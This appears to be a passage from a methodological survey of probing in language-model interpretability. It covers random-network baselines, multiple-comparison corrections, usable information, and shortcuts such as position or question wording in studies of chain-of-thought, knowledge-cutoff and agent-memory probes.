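The theorem implies that the last state alone is enough to identify the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for recovering it to future work. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) attempted approximate recovery. They trained a small network on 640,000 Wikipedia passages to convert a last-token state into input vectors for a second language model, which then generated a reconstruction of the text.

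The method recovered the general topic of a passage much better than its wording. For 16-token passages, it recovered roughly half the words, with ROUGE-1 scores from 0.45 to 0.64 depending on the models. ROUGE-1 measures the overlap in single words regardless of their order. For Llama-3.1-8B, the score fell from about 0.60 for 8-token passages to 0.36 for 64-token passages.

The second model could be producing plausible Wikipedia text without using the hidden state. To test this, Zhao and colleagues paired each state with an unrelated passage and trained the system again. The retrained system did much worse, so the reconstructions do depend on the state. But a state that encoded only the topic would still help the model predict many words. In one example, the model reconstructed a list of films submitted to the 37th Academy Awards as a list for the 80th, with most of the surrounding words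 correct. A score of one half therefore probably overstates how many individual tokens the method can read from the state.

With another Llama model, the score was 0.30 for both 128 and 256 tokens. Two unrelated English passages of that length might score about the same, since they would share many common words.

### Why presence says so little

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) had already described what injectivity would mean for probing. The paper assumes that BERT never gives two words in different sentences or positions the same vector. Let $S$ be the sentence, $R$ its hidden states and $T$ a label such as a part of speech. The mutual information $I(T;S)$ is the number of bits by which knowing the sentence reduces uncertainty about the label.

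The data-processing inequality says that no computation on $S$ can increase its information about $T$. The model computes $R$ from $S$, so $I(T;S) \ge I(T;R)$. But if no two sentences share the same hidden states, one could also compute $S$ from $R$, which gives $I(T;R) \ge I(T;S)$. Therefore

$$I(T;R) = I(T;S).$$

The hidden states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. A perfect probe would therefore measure how well English sentences determine parts of speech, rather than anything specific to BERT.

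Pimentel and colleagues conclude that, in terms of information, a probe that learns the task is no different from one that finds the answer in the hidden states. They also object to using control tasks to choose probes, because this penalises memorisation, which is a normal part of knowing a language. Their argument has the same weakness as the theorem, because they explicitly ignore the limits of floating-point numbers. The later theorem doesn't prove their assumption for BERT, because BERT has no causal mask.

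Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show that real probes can miss information a perfect probe would extract. They compared a multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. If BERT's states identify the word, they contain at least as much information about its part of speech as its fastText vector does. But in six of eleven languages, the estimate of that information was lower for BERT, because the probes had too little data to extract all of it. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract information, but they didn't offer their own measure of this.

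### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed such a measure. They give the example of an encrypted message, which in principle contains as much information about an enemy's plans as the original, because unlimited computation could decrypt it. For a reader with limited computation it is useless. Their definition therefore allows only predictors from a chosen family $V$. For probing, $V$ might be all linear probes:

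$$H_V(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[R](Y)\right], \qquad I_V(R \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid R).$$

Here $f[R](Y)$ is the probability that the predictor $f$ assigns to the correct label given the hidden state. $H_V(Y \mid R)$ is the average log loss, in bits, of the best predictor in the family, and $H_V(Y)$ is the average log loss of the best one without the hidden state. The usable information $I_V$ is $H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid R)$.

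Suppose two earlier tokens are each A or B with equal probability, and two coordinates of the hidden state record them as +1 or −1. The label is whether the tokens are the same. Without the hidden state, the best prediction of the label has an expected log loss of 1 bit. A linear probe does no better, because no weighted sum of the two coordinates separates "same" from "different", so the usable information for linear probes is 0 bits. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the label, so the usable information for that family is 1 bit. If a later layer of the model multiplies the two coordinates and stores the result, a linear probe can also extract the full bit.

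The mutual information is 1 bit in all these cases. Computation can never increase mutual information, but it can increase usable information, as the later layer does for the linear probe.

Measuring usable information makes "the hidden states encode $Y$" a claim that could be false. The claim then means that a stated family of probes $V$ can reduce the log loss in predicting $Y$ by a certain number of bits. That number can differ between layers, or between a trained network and an untrained one, even if all their hidden states identify the prompt. If $V$ is unrestricted, usable information equals mutual information and the claim is trivial again. Usable information reduces to a multiple of $R^2$ when $V$ is linear regression.

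The definition also includes a baseline, $H_V(Y)$, which is the expected log loss of the best predictor that uses only label frequencies, much like the majority baseline. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version, which measures what the hidden state adds beyond another variable, such as the current word.

The choice of baseline can greatly change how much information hidden states appear to add. In Pimentel and colleagues' English data, uncertainty about a word's part of speech is 3.61 bits when only the label frequencies are known. Probes reduce it to 0.39 bits with the word's fastText vector and to 0.23 bits with BERT's hidden states. The hidden states therefore provide 3.38 bits more than the label frequencies, but only 0.16 bits more than the fastText vector.

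Researchers have to estimate these quantities from limited data. Xu and colleagues prove that the error shrinks as the sample grows, but it can be large for complex families of probes. Their definition also doesn't account for how many examples a probe needs to learn the task, whereas the description length in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* does.

Information that is easy to extract from hidden states may still be irrelevant to what the model is doing. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models whether a picture contained a particular object, such as a blue sphere. Linear probes on the hidden states used to produce the one-word answer could identify almost every property tested with near-perfect accuracy, including the colours and number of the other objects, which the question did not mention.

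## Trained BERT and Pythia against a hundred randomised networks

The hidden states of an untrained transformer identify the prompt as fully as those of a trained one. A probe's above-chance accuracy on a trained model is therefore evidence about training only if the probe does worse on random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a statistical test and applies it to BERT and to Pythia-160M, a small language model.

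### A dead salmon and 640 probes

Functional MRI estimates brain activity in thousands of small cubes, or voxels. For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what each person was feeling. They then compared activity in 8,064 voxels between the photographs and periods of rest. Sixteen voxels differed at p < 0.001, including a cluster inside the brain cavity, but none were significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

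About eight of 8,064 voxels should pass that threshold by chance. Standard processing also blurs the image, which makes neighbouring voxels similar, so false positives tend to form clumps that look like active regions. Failing to correct for multiple comparisons was common at the time. In a longer account of the study, Bennett and colleagues report that 26% of the relevant articles in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 had not done so.

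Probing has the same problem. A model with 32 layers produces 640 hidden states for a 20-token prompt, and a researcher can train a probe on each one. If none of the hidden states contains the property, about 0.05 × 640 = 32 probes will still have a p-value below 0.05. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so false positives may occur in adjacent layers. A researcher might then mistake four significant layers in a row for the place where the model stores the property.

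The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 640 probes would need a p-value below 0.000078. This keeps the risk of any false positives to at most 5%, but it can miss real effects, especially when the tests overlap. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a version of the fish experiment with a fully random BERT. The researchers averaged its hidden states over each of 300 sentences from film reviews, then looked for correlations between each sentence's sentiment and the main directions in which the averages varied. Some correlations had p-values below 0.05, although the researchers expect none to remain significant after a correction.

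The salmon's brain had no information about the photographs, but a random network's hidden states do depend on the words in the review. With enough data, a probe can therefore score far above chance on such a network. Correcting for multiple tests won't remove that result, because the information is there, so the researcher needs a baseline other than chance.

### Reporting the best layer

Researchers often probe every layer and report the highest test score, which inflates the result whether or not they test for significance. In the animal task, with thirty equally common names and 1,000 test items, a guesser scores 3.3% on average, with a standard error of 0.57 points. The best of 32 independent guessers would typically score about 4.5%, and the best of 640 about 5.1%. A single probe that scored 5.1% would look clearly significant. Probes on neighbouring layers make many of the same mistakes,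 so the inflation is usually smaller in practice.

Bennett and colleagues distinguish this bias from multiple comparisons. A stricter threshold reduces false positives, but the best layer's score still overestimates the effect, even when the effect is real.

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, show how much selection can raise the chance level. They looked for single coordinates of a hidden state whose sign separates the tokens of one concept, such as animals, from the rest of the vocabulary. A coordinate chosen in advance would score 0.5 by chance. Reporting the best coordinate for each concept raises that level, so they repeated the search with 100 random sets of tokens. The 95th percentile of the best scores was between 0.63 and 0.65, depending on the model. Real concepts averaged 0.85 to 0.88, well above this stricter baseline.

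Another solution is to choose the layer before looking at the test data. Barenholtz (2026) did this in *World Properties without World Models*, a study of place names, by setting aside part of the training data to select the layer.

### The test

The test in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* has three steps.

1. The researcher trains a probe on the trained network and records its score, $T_{\text{obs}}$.
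2. The researcher builds $B$ networks with the same architecture but random weights, and repeats the whole analysis on each, including training a new probe. This gives the null scores $T_1, \ldots, T_B$.
3. The p-value is the share of scores that are at least as high as the trained network's, counting the trained network itself:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

If the trained network were no different from the random ones, its score would be equally likely to take any rank among the $B+1$ scores, so it would rank first with probability $1/(B+1)$. With $B = 100$ random networks, the p-value can't fall below 1/101, or 0.0099. The p-value is 0.0495 if four random networks match or beat the trained one, and 0.059 if five do.

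The test is valid for any number of random networks, but using few of them limits how strong the evidence can be: with 20 comparisons, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) probes Pythia-160M at 32 points during training. It uses 20 random permutations for each of two controls, one with matched random sets of tokens and one with shuffled labels, and treats both only as a check for confounds.

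A hundred networks are also too few if the researcher applies a Bonferroni correction across BERT's twelve layers. Each layer would need a p-value of about 0.0042 or less, which takes at least 239 random networks. Correcting across the 640 probes would take at least 12,799. Comparing the trained network's best layer score with the best layer score from each random network takes much less computation. This is a single test, and because the best layer is selected in every network, the selection bias affects both sides of the comparison.

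The p-value also doesn't measure the size of the advantage. It is 0.0099 whether the trained network beats all the random ones narrowly or by a wide margin, so the researchers report effect sizes too, in standard deviations.

### Sentiment and parts of speech in BERT

For the sentiment task, the researchers averaged BERT's hidden states over each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews and trained a linear probe at each layer to tell positive from negative. They then did the same with 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT. Every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer did significantly better than the random networks. At the usual 5% threshold, this means at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as the trained one at each layer.

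A probe can do well on a random network because each word still has its own vector, and the average of these vectors over a sentence still reflects which words are in it. The probe can learn from the labelled sentences that the vector for "awful" usually means a negative review. This doesn't require attention or any knowledge of English before the probe is trained.

BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because the test could miss a small improvement. With 1,000 sentences, an accuracy of 75% would have a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. The trained model's advantage over the random networks also grew in the later layers, though it never became significant.

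Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, warn against treating brain regions below a significance threshold as inactive, because a significance test cannot confirm that an effect is zero. They recommend showing the weaker results too. A probing study that reported only its significant layers would have hidden the trend in BERT.

In the second experiment, the probe predicted the part of speech of each word in 500 sentences of news text. Accuracy was highest in BERT's middle layers, as in earlier work, and only these layers were significantly better than the random networks. Even these layers outperformed the random networks by much less than they outperformed the majority baseline.

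The paper stresses that the other layers also contain information about parts of speech. A word's identity is often enough to predict its tag, and random layers preserve much of that identity. A layer can therefore encode parts of speech very well and still fail the test, which measures how much better the trained network is than a random one. The paper recommends reporting this difference.

This advantage is surprisingly small compared with the 14 points by which trained BERT beat a fully random version in Ray Choudhury and Kalra's study. The type of random network may partly explain the difference. The paper describes the null models in this experiment as reinitialisations of BERT, but it also says the tags are largely available from the word vectors and survive the random layers. This would make most sense if the random networks had kept BERT's trained word vectors, which would make them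 much harder to beat.

### Place names in Pythia

The third experiment tests a well-known claim about what language models know. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Llama-2 and Pythia models the names of 39,585 places and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the hidden state at the last token of its name. $R^2$ was between 0.88 and 0.91 for the Llama-2 models. They saw this as evidence that language models learn more than superficial statistics and have the basic ingredients of a world model. Garg later compared this study with a baseline that used only the spelling of the names.

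Gurnee and Tegmark themselves raised one rival explanation, that a model might encode only which country each place is in, and the probe could learn where the countries are from its training labels. To test this, they left out one country at a time. For the largest Llama-2 model, an average of 16% of places were then predicted to be closer to a target's true location than the target itself was. This figure was 7% when the country was in the training data, and random predictions would give 50%. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but not in the right place. They considered this weak evidence that the model has a map.

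They probed only from the first layer onwards, so their results don't show how much a probe could predict from the word vectors alone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeated the experiment on Pythia-160M, the smallest model in the original study, and also probed the word vectors. The 100 random networks kept these vectors and had random weights only in their transformer blocks (each layer's attention and feed-forward network). The paper also averaged the hidden states over all the tokens in each name, instead of using only the last token's.

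The word vectors alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, roughly 100 standard deviations above random guessing. $R^2$ fell to about 0.38 after the last random block. The trained model's final layers were about 25 standard deviations above the random networks, so training the blocks made the coordinates easier to decode.

A difference of 25 standard deviations can still be small in practical terms. If the random networks' $R^2$ had a standard deviation of only 0.004, the difference would be 0.1. To support the paper's conclusion that the model learns to encode space beyond what is in the word vectors, the final layers would have to beat the 0.45 that the probe gets from those vectors, not just the random networks' 0.38.

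### What the trained layers add

Barenholtz made that comparison on larger models, using the same places and the original split between training and test data. The table shows $R^2$ for latitude and longitude, and how well the predictions order places within the same country, measured as a correlation. The GloVe vector for a name is the average of its words' vectors. The last row shows a predictor that is given each place's true country and predicts that country's average coordinates.

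| Source of the prediction | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Correlation within countries |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.06 / 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B, word vector of the last token | 0.50 / 0.57 | 0.11 / 0.07 |
| Pythia-2.8B, layer 24 | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.20 / 0.12 |
| Llama-2-7B, word vector of the last token | 0.49 / 0.56 | 0.10 / 0.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 24 | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.23 |
| Average of the true country | 0.96 / 0.97 | – |

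The trained layers add far more in these models than in Pythia-160M, so the small advantage in the Pythia-160M experiment can't settle the claim about Llama-2 on its own. But most of the gain comes from identifying the right country. When Barenholtz removed everything from the hidden states that a linear model could predict from the country, $R^2$ fell to 0.01 or less. The remaining information still helped to order places within a country, with correlations of about 0.5 for both models, so the hidden states contain some geographic detail below the country level.

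The trained layers identify the country from a name much better than the word vectors do. Identifying the country is also closer to Gurnee and Tegmark's rival explanation than to a map. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, the predictions for both models were worse than guessing the average coordinates of the missing continent.

Word vectors can predict coordinates because nearby places tend to appear with the same words. Barenholtz found that the names of eastern places have vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt", while western places are closer to the names of American universities. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how such patterns can make coordinates linearly decodable. In one of its tests, word vectors built without any data on how often the months appear with one another still arranged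 the months in calendar order around a circle.

*Position* (2024) had already used an untrained network to criticise Gurnee and Tegmark's claim. The network's inputs were the true coordinates with random noise added, and a linear probe on its output produced a recognisable world map. This shows that a random network can preserve geography that is in its input, but the noise was equivalent to only a few degrees, so the inputs were already close to the correct answers. The random networks in the Pythia experiment are a fairer test because they use the word vectors that the model learned.

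### Which random network to use

The conclusion depends on which weights are random.

| Null model | What it means if the trained network does better |
|---|---|
| All weights random | Training made the property easier to decode, through the word vectors, the blocks or both |
| Trained word vectors, random blocks | The trained blocks add something that random mixing of the same word vectors does not |
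| One block reset, the rest trained | Decoding the property from later layers depends on that block |
| Partly trained checkpoint | The property became easier to decode later in training |

Resetting one block gives the later blocks inputs unlike any they received in training, so a lower score may reflect general damage rather than the loss of something specific to that block. Checkpoints usually come from a single training run, so they aren't independent random draws, and the p-value formula doesn't apply to them.

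*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomly rotating the hidden states. This makes no difference to an ordinary linear probe, because its weights can be rotated to match. The rotation is useful for claims about individual coordinates, such as the ones Nalagatla and colleagues studied.

Shuffling the labels can't replace any of these. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) measured how similarly two models arrange the same words and compared each score with the scores from 1,000 random reassignments of the words. Even comparisons with an untrained network scored higher than all 1,000 reassignments.

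The size of the random weights matters too. Each block adds its output to the existing vector, so a block with very small weights changes little, and one with large weights can outweigh the original word. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) therefore varies the size of the random weights while keeping the trained word vectors. Researchers who report a random baseline should say how they drew the weights, since a poor choice could make the baseline too easy to beat.

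The most useful null model for claims about earlier input keeps the trained word vectors and randomises the blocks, so any difference must come from the blocks. None of the three experiments tests such a claim directly. Two average over all the tokens of the sentence or name, and the third predicts a word's own tag, so a probe can do well in all three without attention moving anything between positions. A more direct test would probe for the subject's gender at the verb, as Klafka and Ettinger did, and compare the score with that of the same probe on random blocks.

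### Why random transformers are hard to beat

Other interpretability methods also give good results on random transformers. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They had a language model describe what each feature responded to, then measured how well the description predicted where the feature was active. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the scores were similar for trained and random networks.

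They also tested a trained model in which each token got a new random vector every time it appeared. Its scores were close to chance. The random transformers therefore seem to do well because a token has the same vector wherever it occurs, and that vector leaves a recognisable trace in the hidden states.

Heap and colleagues found that the trained and random networks did differ in how many different tokens each feature responded to. In random networks, many features at every layer responded to only one or a few tokens. In trained networks, features in the later layers responded to a wider range, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties. The descriptions could be equally accurate for both kinds of network because a feature that responds only to "dog" is easy to describe.

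Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, found that random blocks can do more than preserve words. They froze the blocks of a two-layer transformer at their random starting values and trained only the input vectors and the output layer. These networks solved four tasks with 100% accuracy. One was adding ten-digit numbers, and another required recalling earlier input. After a sequence such as "a 1 b 2 c 3 d 4 b", the network had to answer "2", the value that followed the first "b".

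The frozen network with random blocks needed a large hidden state to do well on the recall task. With 16 numbers per token instead of 1,024, its accuracy was 7.5%. In a separate test of memorising arbitrary facts, a network with random blocks learned 5% of them, compared with 81% for a fully trained one.

Training the input vectors was also essential. When Zhong and Andreas left these random too and trained only the output layer, accuracy on the recall task fell from 100% to 17.7%. This version is equivalent to a linear probe on a fully random transformer. On the task of adding two numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by 199, it got 48% of the training examples right but only 0.4% of the test examples, about the same as guessing.

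Random transformers are therefore a strong baseline when a property depends mainly on which words are present, as sentiment and parts of speech often do. They are much weaker when the answer depends on matching a token with an earlier one, at least if the input vectors are also random. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests testing a property that is not linearly decodable from the tokens themselves, and this kind of recall task would be a good candidate.

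## Probes that read position or question text instead

Even if a probe does better on a trained network than on every randomly initialized one, it may be relying on a shortcut such as position, because training can make the shortcut easier to decode too. To rule this out, a researcher has to identify the shortcut and measure how well a predictor does using only that shortcut.

### Position in a chain of reasoning

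Language models often answer hard questions better if they first write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* looked for hidden states in these chains that already contain what the model needs to answer. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B reason through questions from 25 tasks, and stored the hidden state at every token the models wrote. They then told each model to answer the same question directly, and replaced the last hidden state of this prompt with a stored one. They labelled the stored state "recovering" if the model answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. On average, 17% of Llama's states and 28% of Qwen's were recovering.

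Linear probes predicted these labels with a mean AUROC of 0.836 for Llama and 0.796 for Qwen, where guessing gives 0.5. But earlier work had found that states near the start of a chain recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore beat guessing by inferring a state's position from the hidden state and predicting the usual success rate at that position.

The researchers used two controls for this. The origin control assigns one random label to each position. For example, all states at the 12th token might be labeled "recovering" and all states at the 13th "failed". A probe can learn these labels only by identifying the position, just as a probe on a word-level control task has to identify the word.

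The within-position control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. If 30% of states at the 12th token and 10% at the 200th are labeled as recovering the answer, those percentages stay the same after shuffling, but the labels no longer match the questions. A probe that uses only position therefore does equally well on real and shuffled labels. An ordinary shuffled-label control mixes labels from different positions, so it would miss this shortcut.

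| Labels | Llama: AUROC | Llama: selectivity | Qwen: AUROC | Qwen: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | | 0.796 | |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.221 | 0.599 | 0.197 |
| Real, shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.284 | 0.532 | 0.263 |

The within-position control gives the better estimate of how much the probes gain from reading position, because it keeps the real success rates. By this estimate, position alone can explain about 15% of the Llama probes' advantage over guessing and 11% of the Qwen probes'.

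Multistep Arithmetic is an exception to these averages. The Llama probe has an AUROC of 0.879 on this task, but its selectivity against the within-position control is only 0.180. The control probe must therefore have scored about 0.70, so its advantage over guessing was about half of the real probe's.

The within-position control also does not rule out every shortcut. States from easy questions may be more likely to recover the answer at every position. A probe that recognises easy questions from their wording would then do better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, which would increase selectivity. The current token might help in the same way, for example if the model has just written the correct answer. Measuring these shortcuts would require baselines that receive only the question or the token.

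### Questions about events after the training cutoff

Several groups have trained probes to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, often with accuracies of 80 to 90%. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, points out that such a probe may only be reading the question text. A model usually fails on questions about events after its training cutoff. If a test mixes these with easy questions about earlier events, the labels "correct" and "before the cutoff" nearly coincide. A probe can then do well by detecting whether the question mentions 2025.

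To separate the two labels, Kazei assembled 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 143 are about well-known facts from before the cutoff, 488 are about later events, and 153 are about obscure facts from before the cutoff, such as who won the Academy Award for Best Actor in 1968. The answers to the obscure questions were probably in the training data, but models often get them wrong. Qwen3-1.7B answered 62% of the well-known questions correctly, 33% of the obscure ones and 20% of those about later events. Kazei could therefore train a correctness probe only on questions about facts from before the cutoff, where detecting the cutoff doesn't help.

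A probe might still use other cues in the question, so Kazei also trained four baselines without hidden states. They used:

- the words and word pairs in the question;
- simple features such as its length, the year it mentions and the number of capitalised words;
- those features plus the subject area;
- all of these features plus the category (well-known, obscure or after the cutoff).

The table compares the best of these baselines with a linear probe on Qwen3-1.7B at its best layer. The probe reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Scores are accuracies in percent.

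| Prediction | Majority baseline | Best question baseline | Hidden states | Gain over question baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, all questions | 70.0 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 2.4 |
| Correct answer, before the cutoff | 52.7 | 81.8 | 84.8 | 3.0 |
| Correct answer, obscure facts only | 66.7 | 83.0 | 80.5 | −2.5 |
| Question is about a later event | 62.2 | 95.2 | 98.2 | 3.0 |
| Refusal or wrong answer | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.4 | 7.4 |
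| Refusal or wrong answer, after the cutoff | 62.6 | 77.4 | 87.0 | 9.6 |

On questions from before the cutoff, the correctness probe beats the majority baseline by 32 points. The question alone accounts for all but 3 of those points, so the margin is not strong evidence that the model represents whether it knows the answer. The simple features reach 81.1%, probably because they help identify the type of question. Qwen3-1.7B got 77% of the history questions from before the cutoff right but only 27% of the cinema questions, so question type can still help predict correctness after the cutoff is removed as a cue.

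The small gains on correctness are within the variation between test sets. They are also biased toward the probe, because Kazei picked the best of 29 layers for the probe but the best of only four baselines. To measure the effect of choosing the best layer, Kazei shuffled the labels and repeated the comparison against the word baseline. The average gain was 0.6 points, and 5% of gains were above about 1.3.

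The hidden states add more when the task is to predict whether the model will refuse or give a wrong answer. Kazei traced this to the wording of the refusals, nearly all of which begin "As of my knowledge cutoff". When the probe's last-layer direction is converted into next-token scores, the ten highest-scoring tokens are all variants of "as". The probe is therefore largely detecting the word the model is about to write. That is information about the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the model has a general representation of what it knows.

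But question features don't explain every correctness probe. On PopQA and TriviaQA, two public sets of factual questions, the hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B added 24.9 and 21.3 points to the best question baseline, while those of Qwen3-1.7B added 4.4 and 9.6. Llama refused to answer 63% of the PopQA questions, so its probe might have been detecting refusals, but the gain was still 20.8 points when Kazei left those questions out. Llama's probes also kept an average of 81% of their margin over the majority baseline when tested on a question set they weren't trained on, so they are unlikely to have relied on the wording of one set. The margins for Qwen3-1.7B and a third model, Gemma 2 2B, disappeared in the same test.

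### When an agent needs its memory

The record of a language model agent's steps on a long task can outgrow the amount of text the model can process. In *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent's hidden states show, before it acts, when it should condense its record (compression) and when it needs earlier evidence that is no longer in the active text (recall). A language model labelled 72,912 decision points from runs on 600 questions, and the probes read the last hidden state of Qwen3.5-9B at each point.

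An agent's record is more likely to need compression when it is long, so a probe could predict this need from length alone. The table shows the AUROC of a linear probe and several baselines.

| Predictor | Compression | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the text and number of turns | 0.751 | 0.552 |
| Length, turns and type of tool used | 0.758 | 0.549 |
| Word frequencies in the recent text | 0.616 | 0.610 |
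| Embedding of the recent text | 0.546 | 0.594 |
| Hidden state | 0.831 | 0.765 |

Length, number of turns and tool type achieve over three-quarters of the probe's advantage over guessing for compression but less than a fifth for recall, so the probe must be using other information for recall.

The two text baselines are weak. They received only the recent text, while the hidden states came from the whole record. They also represent the text crudely, and because a language model assigned the labels, a more capable model given the same text might predict them much better than word frequencies do. The probe's better performance shows that the information is easier to extract from the hidden states, but the text could still contain it.

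Wang and colleagues also removed most of the record, ran the model on what was left, and probed the new hidden states. A step here is one message from the agent and the results of its tool calls.

| Text given to the model | Share of tokens | Compression | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 100% | 0.829 | 0.780 |
| Instructions, task and last four steps | 41.9% | 0.795 | 0.755 |
| Instructions, task and last two steps | 26.0% | 0.776 | 0.761 |
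| Instructions, task and last step | 17.7% | 0.746 | 0.725 |
| Instructions and task only | 8.8% | 0.604 | 0.717 |

With the last two steps, the probes retain most of their accuracy, which the researchers take to mean that recent text contains most of the information needed for these decisions. But in the last row, the model gets only the instructions and the task, with no record of what the agent has done, and the recall probe still scores 0.717. If the instructions and the task stay the same throughout a run, so does this probe's output. The probe is probably identifying the kinds of task in which agents often need recall.

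A control like the within-position one could test this by shuffling the recall labels among the decision points of each run, which would preserve how often each task needs recall but not when. If the probe did as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones, its score would not be evidence that it detects what the agent needs at a particular moment.

### Blank images and shuffled labels

In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) asked nine image question-answering models 1,000 questions each with the original picture, then repeated the questions with a black image and with random noise. Some models nearly always pointed out that the black image showed nothing, while others nearly always invented an answer, with rates of invented answers ranging from 1.1% to 99.4%.

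To test whether the hidden states reflected the missing picture, Hong and Quan trained probes on the last text token to distinguish black images from originals. At the best layer, balanced accuracy was at least 0.99 for every model, including those that nearly always invented an answer. Probes trained to distinguish noise from originals also reached 0.99.

Hong and Quan also trained probes on random labels and concluded that the hidden states do not separate just any division of the images. Like other shuffled-label controls, this one can detect overfitting but not confounding.

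A black image differs from a photograph in brightness, colour and the presence of edges, any one of which is enough to tell them apart. A probe that only detects brightness would score at chance on random labels and almost perfectly on the real ones. The noise images average a medium grey, so brightness is a weaker cue, but their texture is unlike any photograph's. A classifier given a few simple pixel statistics would probably do nearly as well as the probes.

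The probes show that information about the image reaches the last text token. Hong and Quan conclude only that the hidden states register that the image is missing. They say the probes don't show that the hidden states encode the answer to the question, or that the model uses the signal. An earlier version of their paper made a stronger claim.

That earlier version also used a misleading baseline to test whether a model favoured an invented answer over a refusal. It counted the model as favouring invention whenever the model's own response was more probable per word than a fixed refusal sentence. The models always chose the most probable next token, so their own responses, even refusals, were almost certain to score higher, and did so in 6,827 of 6,828 cases. After Hong and Quan corrected the test, the share of all cases in which a model registered the blank image but still invented an answer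 fell from 75.9% to 28.1%.

### Keeping related items together

The way researchers split their data can create another shortcut. The chain-of-thought study has 1.77 million hidden states per layer for Llama, but they come from only 9,120 questions, and states from the same chain are very similar. If a question's states appeared in both the training and test sets, a probe could identify the question and predict the label that most of its training states had. The study therefore uses a grouped split, which divides the questions into five groups, keeps each question's states together, and tests each group with a probe trained on the other four. Wang and colleagues also group their data by question.

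*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* uses broader groups for its templated scenarios. It trains probes on seven types of scenario and tests them on the eighth, so the probes can't rely on a familiar template or setting. It also trains separate probes for Chinese and English, because otherwise the training set might contain a translation of a test scenario.

Kazei's questions come from 21 template files, but the split does not keep questions from the same file together. An automated check found 63 groups of near-duplicate questions about later events. Kazei argues that this helps the question baselines at least as much as the probes, which is plausible but untested.

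Related items can push a score below chance. In Hong and Quan's experiment, each question appears with both an original and a black image. One of the models, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, feeds image information into the text tokens only after the first few layers, so the hidden states for the two versions should be identical before then. The probe's accuracy at the first layer was 0.19, which Hong and Quan describe as chance, although chance in a balanced two-class task is 0.5.

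This probably happened because their split separated many of these pairs. With five random groups, about 80% of test items have their other version in the training set, with the opposite label. A probe that has memorised those labels gets these test items wrong. For the remaining 20%, both versions are in the test set and get the same prediction, so one of the two is right. Perfect memorisation would give an accuracy of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Keeping each pair together would bring the score back to 0.5.

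Grouping prevents a probe from recognising individual items, but it doesn't remove shortcuts that work across groups. For example, new questions about later events also tend to mention recent years, and every chain of thought has early and late positions.

### Adding hidden states to a baseline

Kazei measures what hidden states contribute by subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's. This can understate the contribution, because hidden states may predict less accurately than the baseline and still contain information the baseline lacks. Suppose question features predict correctness with 80% accuracy, hidden states with 78%, and both together with 88%. Subtraction gives hidden states a contribution of −2 points, even though adding them to the question features raises accuracy by 8 points.

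Conditional probing, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2021, measures this directly. The researcher trains one predictor on the baseline's inputs $B$ and another on both $B$ and the hidden states $R$, and compares their scores:

$$\text{gain} = \text{score}(B, R) - \text{score}(B).$$

If the score is the reduction in log loss, the gain measures conditional usable information. The probe scores 2.5 points below the baseline on Kazei's obscure questions, but a positive gain there would show that the hidden states still help with prediction.

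Adding hidden states to the baseline features $B$ can improve prediction through a shortcut that the researcher didn't think to include in $B$. The form of the features also matters. If $B$ contains only word counts, hidden states may add a good deal just by combining the same words more usefully. With few examples, the thousands of extra inputs from the hidden states can cause overfitting and hide a real contribution.

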